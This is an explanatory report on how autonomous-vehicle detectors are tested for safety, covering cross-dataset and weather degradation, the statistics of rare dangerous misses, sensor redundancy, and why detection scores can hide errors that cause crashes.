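Hasan, Liao and colleagues (2020) ran a similar experiment with camera images in *Generalizable Pedestrian Detection*. They used the Caltech dataset, which is ten hours of video from Los Angeles, and CityPersons, which covers 27 cities in and around Germany. They measured the percentage of pedestrians missed, averaged over detector settings that allow between one false alarm per hundred images and one per image.

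| Detector | Trained and tested on Caltech | Trained on CityPersons, tested on Caltech | Trained and tested on CityPersons | Trained on Caltech, tested on CityPersons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGCNet | 4.1 | 10.2 | 8.8 | 41.4 |
| CSP | 5.0 | 12.1 | 11.0 | 43.7 |
| ALFNet | 6.1 | 17.8 | 12.0 | 47.3 |
| Cascade R-CNN | 6.2 | 8.8 | 11.2 | 36.5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 9.7 | 11.8 | 16.4 | 40.8 |

The loss depended heavily on which dataset the detectors were trained on and which they were tested on. Detectors trained on Caltech, which comes from one city and averages less than one person per image, had miss rates on CityPersons about 2.5 to 4.7 times as high as detectors trained on CityPersons itself.

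On Caltech, performance dropped much more for the three detectors designed for pedestrians (BGCNet, CSP and ALFNet) than for the two general object detectors (Cascade R-CNN and Faster R-CNN) when they were trained on other datasets. Hasan and colleagues attribute this to design choices that suit the usual benchmarks, such as boxes with a fixed ratio of height to width. This resembles the way repeated testing gradually fits a detector to its test set, except that here a whole research field did the tuning.

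A newer experiment shows that the problem persists between driving datasets, although it uses the old Faster R-CNN design. In *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity*, Chakraborty, Mitra and colleagues (2026) trained one version on Cityscapes and another on BDD100K, a more varied dataset with night, rain and snow. On the datasets they were trained on, the two versions reached a strict mAP of 0.402 and 0.298 respectively. When each was tested on the other's dataset, one scored 0.275 and the other 0.025, but the paper's text and table disagree about which.

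Differences in label names explain little of the loss across the full set of comparisons. Also accepting labels with a similar meaning raised scores by at most 0.036. Driving datasets also have a recognisable look. When 78 volunteers judged whether pairs of pictures came from the same dataset, they were right 84% of the time.

Experiments of this type change the city, camera, weather and labelling rules at once, so they can show how much performance a detector loses between two datasets, but rarely how much of that loss comes from the camera alone.

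### Darkness, fog and rain with current detectors

*VFM4SDG* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) separates the conditions better. It compares detectors trained on the same 19,395 clear-day images and tested in five conditions on seven classes of road user. The scores are mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

| Detector | Clear day | Clear night | Fog by day | Rain at dusk | Rain at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
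| G-NAS | 58.4 | 45.0 | 36.4 | 35.1 | 17.4 |
| Co-DETR | 68.1 | 50.4 | 43.4 | 40.8 | 18.3 |
| RT-DETR-v4 | 65.9 | 52.2 | 43.5 | 47.7 | 27.5 |
| Co-DETR with VFM4SDG | 71.0 | 56.1 | 47.4 | 50.7 | 29.0 |

The last two detectors use DINOv3, a large vision model pretrained on unlabelled images. RT-DETR-v4 learned from DINOv3's outputs, and VFM4SDG, the paper's own method, also runs DINOv3 alongside the detector. Both hold up better than plain Co-DETR in night rain but still lose more than half their clear-day score. For pedestrians alone, Co-DETR's average precision falls from 72.8 on a clear day to 61.6 on a clear night and 14.7 in night rain. With VFM4SDG, the figures are 73.5, 63.2 and 22.6.

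The two Co-DETR versions lose 15 to 18 points between clear day and clear night, and that drop comes from real darkness because the night images are ordinary recordings. The rain and at least part of the fog are probably computer-rendered onto photographs, so those columns are weaker evidence about real weather. These detectors were trained only on clear-day images, so all these losses are larger than a carmaker should expect in conditions that its own training data cover.

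Most of the losses were missed objects. Zhang and colleagues applied artificial weather and style changes of increasing strength to 2,000 test images. As the changes grew stronger, Co-DETR missed steadily more objects, but it rarely confused one class with another, and its false alarms stayed low or fell. It tended to treat the objects it missed as background, so the rest of the driving software would have no detection to check.

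Adding artificial variety during training helped only a little. Six techniques were tested, which alter either the training images or the network's internal features. The best raised Co-DETR's average score over the five conditions from 44.2 to 47.0, and one lowered it to 43.0.

### A stop sign in simulated weather

A simulator can vary one condition at a time. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology simulated a car approaching a stop sign at 30 miles per hour (*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, 2026). They combined three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun direction and sun height with four degrees of obstruction, for a total of 3⁵ × 4 = 972 scenarios. A further 1,056 scenarios added harsher weather and more obstacles.

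Five general-purpose detectors judged each frame, and the researchers averaged their confidence that it showed a stop sign. To pass, the average had to reach 0.75 before the car came within its stopping distance. With speed $s$ in kilometres per hour, reaction time $t$ in seconds and tyre friction $f$, they calculated that distance in metres as

$$d=\frac{s\,t}{3.6}+\frac{s^2}{250\,f}.$$

At 30 miles per hour (about 48 km/h) with a reaction time of one second, the stopping distance is about 26 metres on dry asphalt (friction coefficient $f=0.75$) and 51 metres on wet asphalt ($f=0.25$).

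Many scenarios passed. Fog and low sun did the most harm of the five weather settings, but an obstruction alone could cause a failure in clear weather. With a parked ambulance covering part of the sign, average confidence was still near zero at the stopping distance and passed 0.75 only within 14 metres. In some runs, confidence also fell as the car came closer. In night rain with the same ambulance, it rose to 0.68 at about 17 metres, then fell to 0.55 at 14 metres before recovering.

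In the real-vehicle check, a car made two runs towards a stop sign with a person standing partly in front of it. At 10 miles per hour, the detector's average confidence dropped from 0.85 to 0.15 at about 10 metres and recovered by 7 metres, just outside the car's stopping distance of 6 metres. At 25 miles per hour, confidence stayed near zero until the car was inside its stopping distance of 19 metres. These runs support the findings on obstruction, but they did not test fog or rain, which the simulator draws in a simplified way.

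### How far ahead can a detector see in the rain?

Spraying water on a test track is more realistic than simulating rain, but less realistic than natural weather. In *Perception Characteristics Distance* (2025), Jiang, Shi and colleagues drove a camera car towards a red saloon and a dummy pedestrian on a track in Virginia, where towers can spray artificial rain. They wanted to know how far away a detector can still find the object reliably.

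Their measure starts with the IoU of each detection multiplied by its confidence. This number, $Y$, tends to fall and fluctuate as the distance $x$ grows, so they estimate both its average and its spread at each distance. The reliable distance is the farthest point at which $Y$ is likely enough to exceed a quality threshold $q$:

$$D=\max\{x: P(Y_x>q)>p\}.$$

With $q$ and $p$ both at 0.5, for example, the detector has a better than even chance of a detection of at least that quality at distance $D$. To compare detectors, they average $D$ over many values of $q$ and $p$. These are the averages for the saloon, in metres:

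| Detector | Clear day | Rain by day | Rain at night | Rain at night with streetlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | 105 | 57 | 4 | 5 |
| Grounding DINO | 93 | 87 | 30 | 34 |
| YOLOX | 73 | 52 | 24 | 32 |
| DyHead | 71 | 66 | 22 | 37 |
| GLIP | 60 | 43 | 37 | 34 |

Deformable DETR has the longest range on a clear day and by far the shortest in night rain. Daytime rain shortens Grounding DINO's range by only 6 metres, but going from day to night in the rain shortens it by another 57. The track tests did not include a clear night, so they did not measure the effect of darkness without rain.

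Average detection distances for the dummy pedestrian ranged from 14 to 27 metres on a clear day and from 5 to 24 metres in night rain. Rain also lengthens the stopping distance. By the formula above, a car at 30 miles per hour needs 51 metres to stop on a wet road, and none of the five detectors had an average detection distance that long in night rain, even for the saloon.

These figures shouldn't be taken as the range of any car on sale. None of the detectors had extra training for the track, each used a single camera, and every result comes from one saloon and one dummy. The dummy also wore a plastic poncho that made it easier to see. The paper gives conflicting rainfall rates, from 20 to 64 millimetres an hour, all very heavy. Outside testers have directly measured how production cars brake for pedestrians at night.

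None of these experiments isolates the effect of snow or a damaged sensor. The closest is the rain setting in Vassilev and colleagues' simulator, which also puts water droplets on the camera.

### Does the better detector stay better?

Developers can reply that they don't need to test every condition, because a model that scores higher on their own data will usually score higher elsewhere too. Research on image classification provides good evidence for this. Every model was less accurate on Recht and colleagues' new test images, but the ranking barely changed. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found a strong correlation between scores on data from inside and outside the training distribution for many models, including classifiers of satellite images and wildlife photographs.

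Object detectors show a similar trend, at least among older designs. *COCO-O* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested detectors on everyday objects under six natural shifts and found that detectors with higher scores on the original images also tended to score higher on the new ones.

The rule has exceptions. Miller and colleagues found weaker correlations for some artificial corruptions and for a set of tissue images, and *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) reports cases in which the correlation is negative.

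The driving experiments above allow a direct check. A rank correlation is 1 if two tests put the detectors in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Calculated from the published scores, the values are:

| Home test | Test elsewhere | Detectors | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day (Zhang and colleagues) | Clear night | 13 | 0.91 |
| Clear day (Zhang and colleagues) | Rain at night | 13 | 0.54 |
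| CityPersons (Hasan and colleagues) | Caltech | 8 | 0.57 |
| Caltech (Hasan and colleagues) | CityPersons | 7 | 0.25 |
| Clear day, distance to saloon (Jiang and colleagues) | Rain at night | 5 | −0.60 |

The comparisons with only five to eight detectors are rough, and a single detector can change them a lot. Still, the ranking stays much more stable from day to night than under the harsher changes. Co-DETR ranks second of 13 on clear days but tenth in night rain. Hasan and colleagues write that the order mostly holds for detectors trained on Caltech, but in their table Faster R-CNN moves from sixth of seven to second.

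A ranking of detectors probably holds when the change in conditions is mild and the detectors have similar designs and training data, so that the better one is better at everything. The ranking is less reliable when one detector has been tuned to data from the original conditions or had much broader pretraining than the others.

A change in the mix of daytime and night-time pedestrians can alone change which detector has the higher overall recall. Suppose detector A has a recall of 0.98 by day and 0.80 at night, and detector B has 0.96 and 0.90. If 90% of pedestrians appear by day, overall recall is 0.962 for A and 0.954 for B. If 60% do, it is 0.908 for A and 0.936 for B. B has the higher overall recall whenever the daytime share is below about 83%.

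A stable ranking helps a team choose a model, but it doesn't help them show that the model meets a requirement such as a recall of 0.93, because that depends on the model's absolute performance. Zhang and colleagues' version of Co-DETR ranks first on clear days and second in night rain, but its score is 59% lower in night rain than on clear days.

### Does broader training data close the gap?

Training on broader data helps detectors cope with these changes. Mao and colleagues found that an ordinary Faster R-CNN lost 55.7% of its score on their shifted images, and that large pretrained models did much better. The detectors that used DINOv3 also lost less in night rain. On the test track, GLIP and Grounding DINO, both trained on large collections of images with text, detected the saloon at the longest range in night rain.

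Hasan and colleagues measured how much varied training data helps pedestrian detection. Cascade R-CNN had a miss rate of 6.2% on Caltech after training on Caltech. Its miss rate was only 3.2% after training without any Caltech images on Wider Pedestrian, a collection of 90,000 street and surveillance images from other sources. On the more varied CityPersons, training on Wider Pedestrian gave a miss rate of 16.0%, worse than the 11.2% from training on CityPersons itself. Adding a second stage of training on a large European driving dataset reduced this to 9.7%. Varied data alone gave better results than the small Caltech dataset, but improving on CityPersons, a better dataset, also took images from similar roads.

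The improvement on Caltech did not extend to pedestrians who appeared only 50 to 75 pixels tall, usually because they were farther away. The miss rate for them rose from 7.4% to 10.8%, while the rate for people who were mostly hidden fell from 55.3% to 31.7%.

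## Can a test set show that dangerous misses are rare enough?

Missing a pedestrian is dangerous if the miss lasts until the car can no longer stop. A miss of a few frames is harmless if the detector finds the person soon afterwards. Developers need to know how often dangerous misses happen per encounter, meaning one approach to one pedestrian. The acceptable rate is far below the 5% or 10% of missed boxes in a typical detection score, and even a test with no dangerous misses is weak evidence for a rate that low unless the test is very large.

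### The rule of three

Suppose a detector has a probability $p$ of a dangerous miss in each encounter, and the encounters are independent. The chance of getting through $n$ encounters without a miss is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

By the rule of three, if a detector has no misses in n encounters, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is about 3/n. A detector that finds all 200 children in a test set could therefore still have a miss rate for children as high as 1.5%. To show fewer than one dangerous miss in 100,000 encounters, a team needs about 300,000 encounters without one. For 99% confidence, the 3 is replaced by 4.6, and the team needs about 460,000.

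Good detectors often fail such a test. A detector that misses exactly 1 in 100,000 encounters has a 5% chance of getting through 300,000 without a miss, as intended. But one that misses half as often has only a 22% chance of passing, and one that misses a tenth as often has a 74% chance. The team could instead test 474,000 encounters and allow one miss, which gives the same protection against passing a bad detector. The detector that misses a tenth as often would then pass 92% of the time.

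The team has to choose between these plans in advance. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025), a review of ways to reduce test driving, warns against extending a test after a disappointing result, because this gives an inadequate system another chance to pass by luck. Three separate attempts at the 300,000-encounter test would raise the borderline detector's chance of passing from 5% to 14%.

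### Frames are not encounters

Test sets usually consist of video clips, and a developer who counts every frame as a separate case will get a bound that is much too low. If $n$ frames come in clips of $m$ frames each, and $r$ is the correlation between misses within a clip, the effective sample size is about

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)r}.$$

The denominator is the factor by which the correlation increases the variance of the measured miss rate. The error on each frame is correlated with the errors on the $m-1$ others in its clip, so these errors don't average out.

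If a system misses nothing in 300 clips of 100 frames each, treating all 30,000 frames as independent gives an upper bound on the miss rate of 3/30,000, or 0.01%. If frames within a clip have a correlation of $r = 0.9$, the effective sample size is 30,000/90.1, or about 333, and the bound rises to 0.9%. Longer clips would barely help, because each clip counts for at most $1/r$ independent cases, here about 1.1. The team needs to film more people and places. If all 300 clips came from a few drives, even 333 is too high an estimate of the effective sample size.

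The correlation is hard to measure because a test without misses can't show whether misses come in clusters. The team must assume a value or estimate it from milder errors, such as late detections. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) instead uses a rough rule, counting one frame for every 1 to 10 metres driven. Even with the 10-metre spacing, a pedestrian visible from 50 metres away counts about five times.

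### The long tail

Most of the 300,000 encounters would be with ordinary pedestrians. Very few would be with someone lying in the road, a child in a carnival costume or a person hidden behind the mattress they are carrying. There are many such cases, each very rare, and engineers call them the long tail.

Suppose a detector always misses 1,000 unusual kinds of pedestrian and detects everyone else. Each kind appears once in a billion encounters, so the true miss rate is one in a million. A random sample of 300,000 encounters has a 74% chance of containing none of these pedestrians, in which case the measured miss rate is zero overall and on every slice. Reweighting the slices doesn't help, because it only changes how much the encounters already in the sample count.

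The rule of three still holds in this example. Its bound of 1 in 100,000 covers everything the random sample could have contained, including the unusual kinds, so it is better to report the bound than the zero. But this requires a random sample. If the recording cars never go out during carnival, or annotators discard the clips they can't make sense of, a larger test set will have the same gaps. Betschinske and colleagues point out that a poor collection strategy may never reach full coverage, however much data it yields.

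A long tail also makes a detector slow to improve. Finding and fixing one of the 1,000 kinds removes 0.1% of the misses, whereas each fix would remove 20% if the same miss rate came from five kinds.

Developers can use other sources of data for rare events that they think of. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe the methods behind a BMW system that drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h without the driver watching the road. One of their examples, with simplified numbers, is a tree falling between the car and the vehicle ahead. They assume that one fall on a German motorway was reported in ten years, and cautiously raise this to one every five years. From the amount of traffic, they estimate that a tree would fall into the gap about six times in a billion hours of driving, with a severe injury in a tenth of those cases.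 They accept this risk without designing anything for it.

Werling and colleagues could estimate this risk only because someone had thought of falling trees. They acknowledge that developers may overlook a hazard completely, and that the mix of hazards may change, perhaps because of the automated cars themselves. Their framework therefore includes monitoring customers' cars after release.

### Hundreds of millions of miles

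Driving on public roads is the most direct test, because cars meet unusual cases there as often as those cases really occur, but it requires a very long distance. The classic calculation comes from *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. It starts from the human record of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it does no worse. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports the same figure. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

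Measuring the death rate takes much longer than showing that it is below a limit. After $k$ deaths, the 95% margin of error is about $1.96/\sqrt{k}$ of the estimate. A 20% margin therefore requires about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the hundred cars. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone can't provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before release. At the time, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles, Paddock told GlobalSpec, an engineering news site.

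The number of years needed depends heavily on the size of the fleet. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 discussion on a system safety mailing list, one participant asked why the calculation used only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove an hour a day on 250 days a year, they would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years.

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has since reached the lower figure of 275 million miles. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) reports that it had driven 271 million miles without a human driver. *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (El Español, 2026) reports that it adds about 50 million a quarter, so it has now passed 275 million. That distance is enough only if nobody died. With one death, the requirement rises to 435 million miles, and with two to 578 million. Still, a large fleet already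 in service can now drive far enough to compare its death rate with that of human drivers, which in 2016 looked impossible to do before release.

Measuring safety by more frequent kinds of crash takes far fewer miles. Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that using injuries instead of deaths would cut the data needed in Germany by a factor of about 100. In Atlanta, according to Waymo (2026), its cars had driven 5.4 million miles, over which human drivers would have had about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries. Cars only as safe as human drivers would have a 30% chance of no such crash over that distance ($e^{-1.2}$). For the more common crashes with any injury or an airbag deployment, the same miles were enough to show a statistically significant difference from human drivers.

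The totals are also most informative about the places where the cars drove. By Waymo's count to March 2026, 90% of the miles came from Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles, where it rarely snows. Waymo's safety page shows separate comparisons only for cities with enough miles.

Mileage measures crashes, and a crash needs no annotator to find it. A missed pedestrian who steps back onto the kerb in time leaves no such trace. To count misses, someone has to label the recordings, and Gottschalk and colleagues worked out what that would cost if the standard were deaths on German roads:

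- In 2019, people in Germany drove about 250 million kilometres for every road death. At one frame every 10 metres, that is 25 billion frames.
- The rule of three raises this to 75 billion.
- They wanted a system ten times as safe as human drivers, with perception errors causing at most half of its deaths. These two conditions multiply the number by 20, to 1.5 trillion frames.
- At five minutes a frame and the minimum wage, labelling would cost about €1.16 trillion, a third of Germany's economic output that year.

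This was their cheapest scenario.

### After a software update

The 271 million miles also span years of software changes. Betschinske and colleagues warn that even a small change to a system can alter its behaviour so much that earlier results no longer represent it. If Waymo released a new version every quarter and didn't count earlier miles, 50 million miles without a death would only show that the new version's death rate was below 6 per 100 million miles, about 5.5 times the human rate.

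Discarding all earlier evidence after every update is too strict, because most of the system usually stays the same. But there is no accepted way to calculate how much of that evidence still applies.

Perception teams have an advantage here because they can store the sensor data from their encounters and run each new version of the detector on it. Betschinske and colleagues describe this as common industry practice. This works when only the software has changed. A new camera or mounting position requires new recordings, and old recordings become less representative as traffic changes.

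### Testing hard cases more often

Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways to reduce the amount of test driving. They found that all ten had gaps or other serious weaknesses and that none could fully replace road tests. Some can still greatly reduce the amount of data needed when their assumptions hold.

One is to test difficult conditions more often than they occur, then correct for it. If $z_i$ is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, the corrected miss rate is

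$$\hat p=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i z_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{P_{\text{road}}(x_i)}{P_{\text{test}}(x_i)}.$$

The weight $w_i$ is small for situations that the test contains too often. Statisticians call this importance sampling.

Suppose 1% of encounters take place in night rain. A team tests 3,000 of these and finds no dangerous miss, so the upper bound on the miss rate in night rain is 0.1%. Night rain then adds at most 1% of 0.1%, or 1 in 100,000, to the overall miss rate. A random sample would need 300,000 encounters to include 3,000 in night rain, so testing this condition directly takes 99% fewer encounters.

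The team still knows nothing about the other 99% of encounters. To show from test results alone that they add less than another 1 in 100,000, it would need to test about 297,000 of those encounters. The team saves testing only if it has another reason to believe they are much safer. The weights also have to be right. If night rain makes up 2% of encounters rather than 1%, its share of the bound doubles.

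Importance sampling is common in simulated tests, but Betschinske and colleagues found no published work that used it to justify a shorter road test. Routes differ in too many ways for engineers to calculate the weights easily. Engineers also risk choosing routes where the system's earlier failures were coincidental. The only way to shorten the test that Betschinske and colleagues consider safe is to leave out conditions in which the system is certain to be inactive.

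A team can also learn from near misses. It can record how far away the detector first finds each pedestrian, then use extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large or small values, to estimate how often detection comes too late. In studies that Betschinske and colleagues reviewed, similar methods predicted collision rates that agreed with accident statistics, and needed much less driving than a simple count. But the predictions depended heavily on how the researchers measured a near miss. The method also assumes that a complete miss is an extreme case of late detection, which may not be true when the detector never recognises a person in a costume.

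### Counting earlier evidence

Bayesian statistics lets engineers formally include what they already know. They start with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible miss rate, and update it with the test results. With a flat prior, which treats all rates as equally likely, $n$ clean encounters again give an upper bound of about $3/n$. If an earlier version of the detector had 200,000 clean encounters and the team counts them in full, the new version needs only 100,000 more to bring the bound down to about 1 in 100,000.

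An updated detector should not get credit for an earlier version's test results if the update changed how it behaves. Betschinske and colleagues found no standard method for turning results from an earlier system, or an expert's opinion, into a prior.

The prior affects the upper bound even when there is no earlier evidence. Jeffreys' prior, a common choice for such cases, gives more weight to rates near zero than a flat prior does. It lowers the upper bound to about $1.9/n$, so a team would need 192,000 clean encounters instead of 300,000, even though it has learned nothing more about the detector. The review recommends the flat prior until there is an accepted way to include other information.

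### Three sensors and a vote

The largest savings come from redundancy. Werling and colleagues work through the example of a stopped vehicle that sticks out partly into the lane. They assume that a car meets one every 50 hours, and that a tenth of collisions would cause an injury in the most serious of their three classes. If the system may cause one such injury in a billion hours, it may fail to react in only one of 2 million encounters:

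$$\frac{10^{-9}}{0.02\times0.1}=5\times10^{-7}.$$

By the rule of three, a direct test would take 6 million encounters without a dangerous miss. The framework's estimate, which is an average and not a 95% bound, would still take about 2 million. Neither the road nor a test track can supply that many.

They therefore propose three separate detection channels, one each for camera, lidar and radar, and let the car brake if at least two of them detect an obstacle. In a simpler example with pedestrians, the three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 people in 1,000 encounters. Werling and colleagues estimate each miss rate as $(k+1)/(n+2)$, where $k$ is the number of misses. This is the average under a flat prior, and gives 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. The vote fails when at least two sensors miss the same person. If their errors are independent, the probability of this is the chance that exactly two sensors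 miss someone plus the chance that all three do:

$$p=p_1p_2(1-p_3)+p_1(1-p_2)p_3+(1-p_1)p_2p_3+p_1p_2p_3\approx1.1\times10^{-5}.$$

Testing the combined system directly would take about 100,000 clean encounters to reach the same estimate, or 100 times as many.

Setting each sensor's miss rate at its 95% upper bound instead (3.0, 4.7 and 6.3 per 1,000) gives $6.3\times10^{-5}$, nearly six times as high. That is still a remarkably low rate to get from a test of 1,000 encounters, but it depends entirely on the assumption that the sensors' errors are independent.

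### When sensors fail together

Suppose that something such as dense spray from a lorry defeats two of the three sensors at once in one encounter in 10,000. This alone adds $10^{-4}$ to the failure rate of the vote, about nine times the $1.1\times10^{-5}$ that Werling and colleagues calculated. The test would probably not reveal it, since 1,000 encounters have only about a 10% chance of including such a case.

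Gottschalk and colleagues give a formula for the simpler case of two sensors that each miss a share $p$ of pedestrians. If $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses, the probability that both miss the same person is approximately

$$p_{\text{both}}\approx p^2+\rho p.$$

With a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 for each sensor, this gives:

| Correlation between misses | Both sensors miss the same person |
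|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 91,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 2,000 |

Here, even a correlation of 0.01 between two subsystems' misses makes joint misses 11 times as common as they would be if the subsystems were independent. In the German calculation, using two independent subsystems reduces the number of test frames needed from 1.5 trillion to 52 million. With a correlation of 0.01, the test needs 36.9 billion frames.

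Gottschalk and colleagues also measured correlations between the errors of simple neural networks on small pictures. Two networks trained on the same images had a correlation of about 0.7. Training them on separate images reduced it to 0.58 for handwritten letters and about 0.65 for photographs, while changing the network's design made almost no difference. When the two networks received views of the same three-dimensional digit from different angles, the correlation was only about 0.25. These networks got roughly a tenth to a third of the pictures wrong, and a camera differs more from a radar than one view of a digit does from another, so the figures can't be applied to a car. They suggest, however, that using different sensors reduces the correlation between errors more than using different software does.

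Werling and colleagues take both precautions, using three types of sensor and training each on separate data. Where they can identify a common cause, they recommend splitting the test data by that cause and estimating the miss rates separately. Suppose 5% of encounters take place in heavy spray, and each of two sensors misses 1% of people in spray and 0.05% otherwise. Multiplying the sensors' overall miss rates gives an estimate that both miss the same person once in about 1,050,000 encounters. Multiplying the rates separately for each condition, then weighting the results by how common each condition is, gives once in about 191,000, even though the sensors' errors are independent within each condition.

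This only works for common causes that someone has identified. Werling and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to estimate the remaining dependence from so few failures. Gottschalk and colleagues calculated that proving the correlation is low enough takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly. A developer who wants the hundredfold saving therefore has to justify independence largely with engineering arguments, such as those about how the sensors work and what could affect several of them at once.

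### Fixing the misses

All these calculations also assume that nobody has adapted the detector to the test encounters. Suppose it misses three people in 300,000 encounters, and the developers retrain it until it finds all three. A second run on the same data shows no misses, and the rule of three seems to support a miss rate below 1 in 100,000. But the detector may have improved only on those three people, and may still miss about three in any new set of 300,000 encounters.

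Werling and colleagues recommend restricting the developers' access to the verification data. With this restriction, proving a very low miss rate takes a lot of data, because a team that finds and fixes a miss needs another 300,000 encounters to make the same claim for the new version.

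## Why can a vehicle be unsafe when its detector scores well?

Even with perfect test data, a detection score measures only the detector. Recall and mAP weight all objects of a class and all frames equally, but whether a miss hurts anyone depends on which object the detector missed, when and for how long, and what the rest of the driving software did meanwhile.

### Five misses in a hundred frames

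Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second) and its detector processes 10 frames a second. A pedestrian is in view for 100 frames and goes undetected in five of them, so recall is 95%.

If the five misses are scattered, each gap lasts 0.1 seconds and the car covers 1.4 metres. Driving systems normally pass detections to a tracker, which links detections of the same object over time and estimates its speed. The tracker can bridge a gap of one frame by predicting where the pedestrian has moved, so these misses may well be harmless. If the five misses come in a row, recall is still 95%, but the gap lasts 0.5 seconds and the car covers about 7 metres.

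The longer gap does most harm if it comes just as the pedestrian steps off the kerb. The tracker last recorded the pedestrian standing still, so it predicts that they haven't moved, and the car brakes half a second late. At 50 km/h, the car travels about 7 metres in that time. By the stopping-distance formula that Vassilev and colleagues used, braking from that speed on dry asphalt takes 13.3 metres. A car that had just enough room to stop without the delay would therefore hit the pedestrian at about 36 km/h.

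Recall can't distinguish these cases because it ignores the order of the frames. *Towards Stable 3D Object Detection* (2024) makes this point about detection measures in general. Tracking measures follow objects over time but mainly check whether the software keeps linking detections to the right object.

Some scores include more than hits and misses. The nuScenes detection score (NDS) combines mAP with five average errors of the detected boxes, $e_1$ to $e_5$, which cover position, size, direction, velocity and attributes such as whether a car is parked:

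$$\text{NDS}=\frac{1}{10}\Big[5\,\text{mAP}+\sum_{k=1}^{5}\big(1-\min(1,e_k)\big)\Big].$$

*nuScenes* (2019) introduced its detection score because mAP does not measure velocity, and the score remains in use, for example in *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026). But it is an average over objects and frames. It also caps each error, so an average velocity error of 10 metres per second lowers the score no more than one of 1 metre per second.

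### Nearly perfect detections that cause a crash

In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (2023), Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues at the British company Five AI looked for the highest detection score at which a car would still crash. They inserted errors directly into the object list received by the planner, the software that chooses the car's path and speed. They tested two planners in five simulated scenarios, with other cars as the only road users.

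Their search had two stages. It first hid one car from the planner for a whole run. If that caused a collision, it shortened the gap until the gap was barely long enough to cause one. It then restored some of the missing detections at random, with small errors in position and direction, and kept a change only if the score rose and the car still crashed. These are the results when the search tried to maximise NDS:

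| Scenario | Boxes missed | Recall | Average position error | NDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left turn across traffic | 1 of 390 | 99.7% | 0.06 m | 0.98 |
| Right turn | 27 of 627 | 95.7% | 0.02 m | 0.97 |
| Overtaking a stationary vehicle | 22 of 728 | 97.0% | 0.10 m | 0.96 |
| Following a car that overtakes | 67 of 682 | 90.2% | 0.00 m | 0.94 |
| Following a car in its lane | 148 of 475 | 68.8% | 0.06 m | 0.81 |

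In the left turn, one missed box and position errors of a few centimetres were enough to cause a collision. In the simplest task, following a car in its lane, the search had to hide nearly a third of the boxes to cause one. Most of the error sets scored higher than BEVFusion, a leading detector at the time, did on at least 99% of nuScenes scenes.

The experiment shows that such errors exist, but not that they are common. Sadeghi and colleagues first tuned the system until 100 random samples of BEVFusion-like errors caused no collision in any scenario. By the rule of three, that still allows a collision rate of up to 3% in each. When they slightly altered the dangerous errors at random, most soon became harmless, so a crash needed a rather specific combination. Yet the individual errors were quite typical under their statistical model of BEVFusion. They could not calculate how often a dangerous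 combination would arise, and a developer with only the detection score could not either.

They also tried a score that gives half its weight to the longest unbroken run of misses. This score separates the two cases in the 100-frame example, but in four of the five scenarios the search still found collisions in which the detector scored 0.97 or more. In these collisions, the search had often replaced misses with position errors.

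### Judging an error by its effect on the plan

Another approach is to run the planner twice, once with the true objects and once with the detected ones, and compare the results. In each run, the planner gives a probability to each place the vehicle might be in the next few seconds. Planner divergence, which Philion and colleagues proposed in 2020, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, a standard measure of how much they differ. If the detector misses a parked car behind the vehicle, the plan barely changes, so the error counts for little.

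Li and Yang (2023), of the autonomous driving company QCraft, argue in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* that a detection error that greatly changes the car's plan can be less dangerous than one that changes it slightly. If the detector reports a traffic cone that isn't there, the car may take a wide but safe detour. A small error in the position of a real cone may cause only a slight swerve, but one that ends in a fatal collision.

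Their own measure uses the values that the planner assigns to each possible action. Let $a^*$ be the best action given the true objects, $U(a)$ the expected value of action $a$ given the true objects, and $\hat U(a)$ its expected value given the detected ones. The impact of an error is

$$I=\min_a\Big(\big[\hat U(a^*)-\hat U(a)\big]-\big[U(a^*)-U(a)\big]\Big).$$

In one paper's example, a cone stands at the side of the road, but the detector places it in the car's path. The planner scores hitting a cone at −10, braking hard at −5 and driving past at 0. Driving on scores 5 points higher than braking with the cone's true position but 5 points lower with the detected one, so the detection error has an impact of −10.

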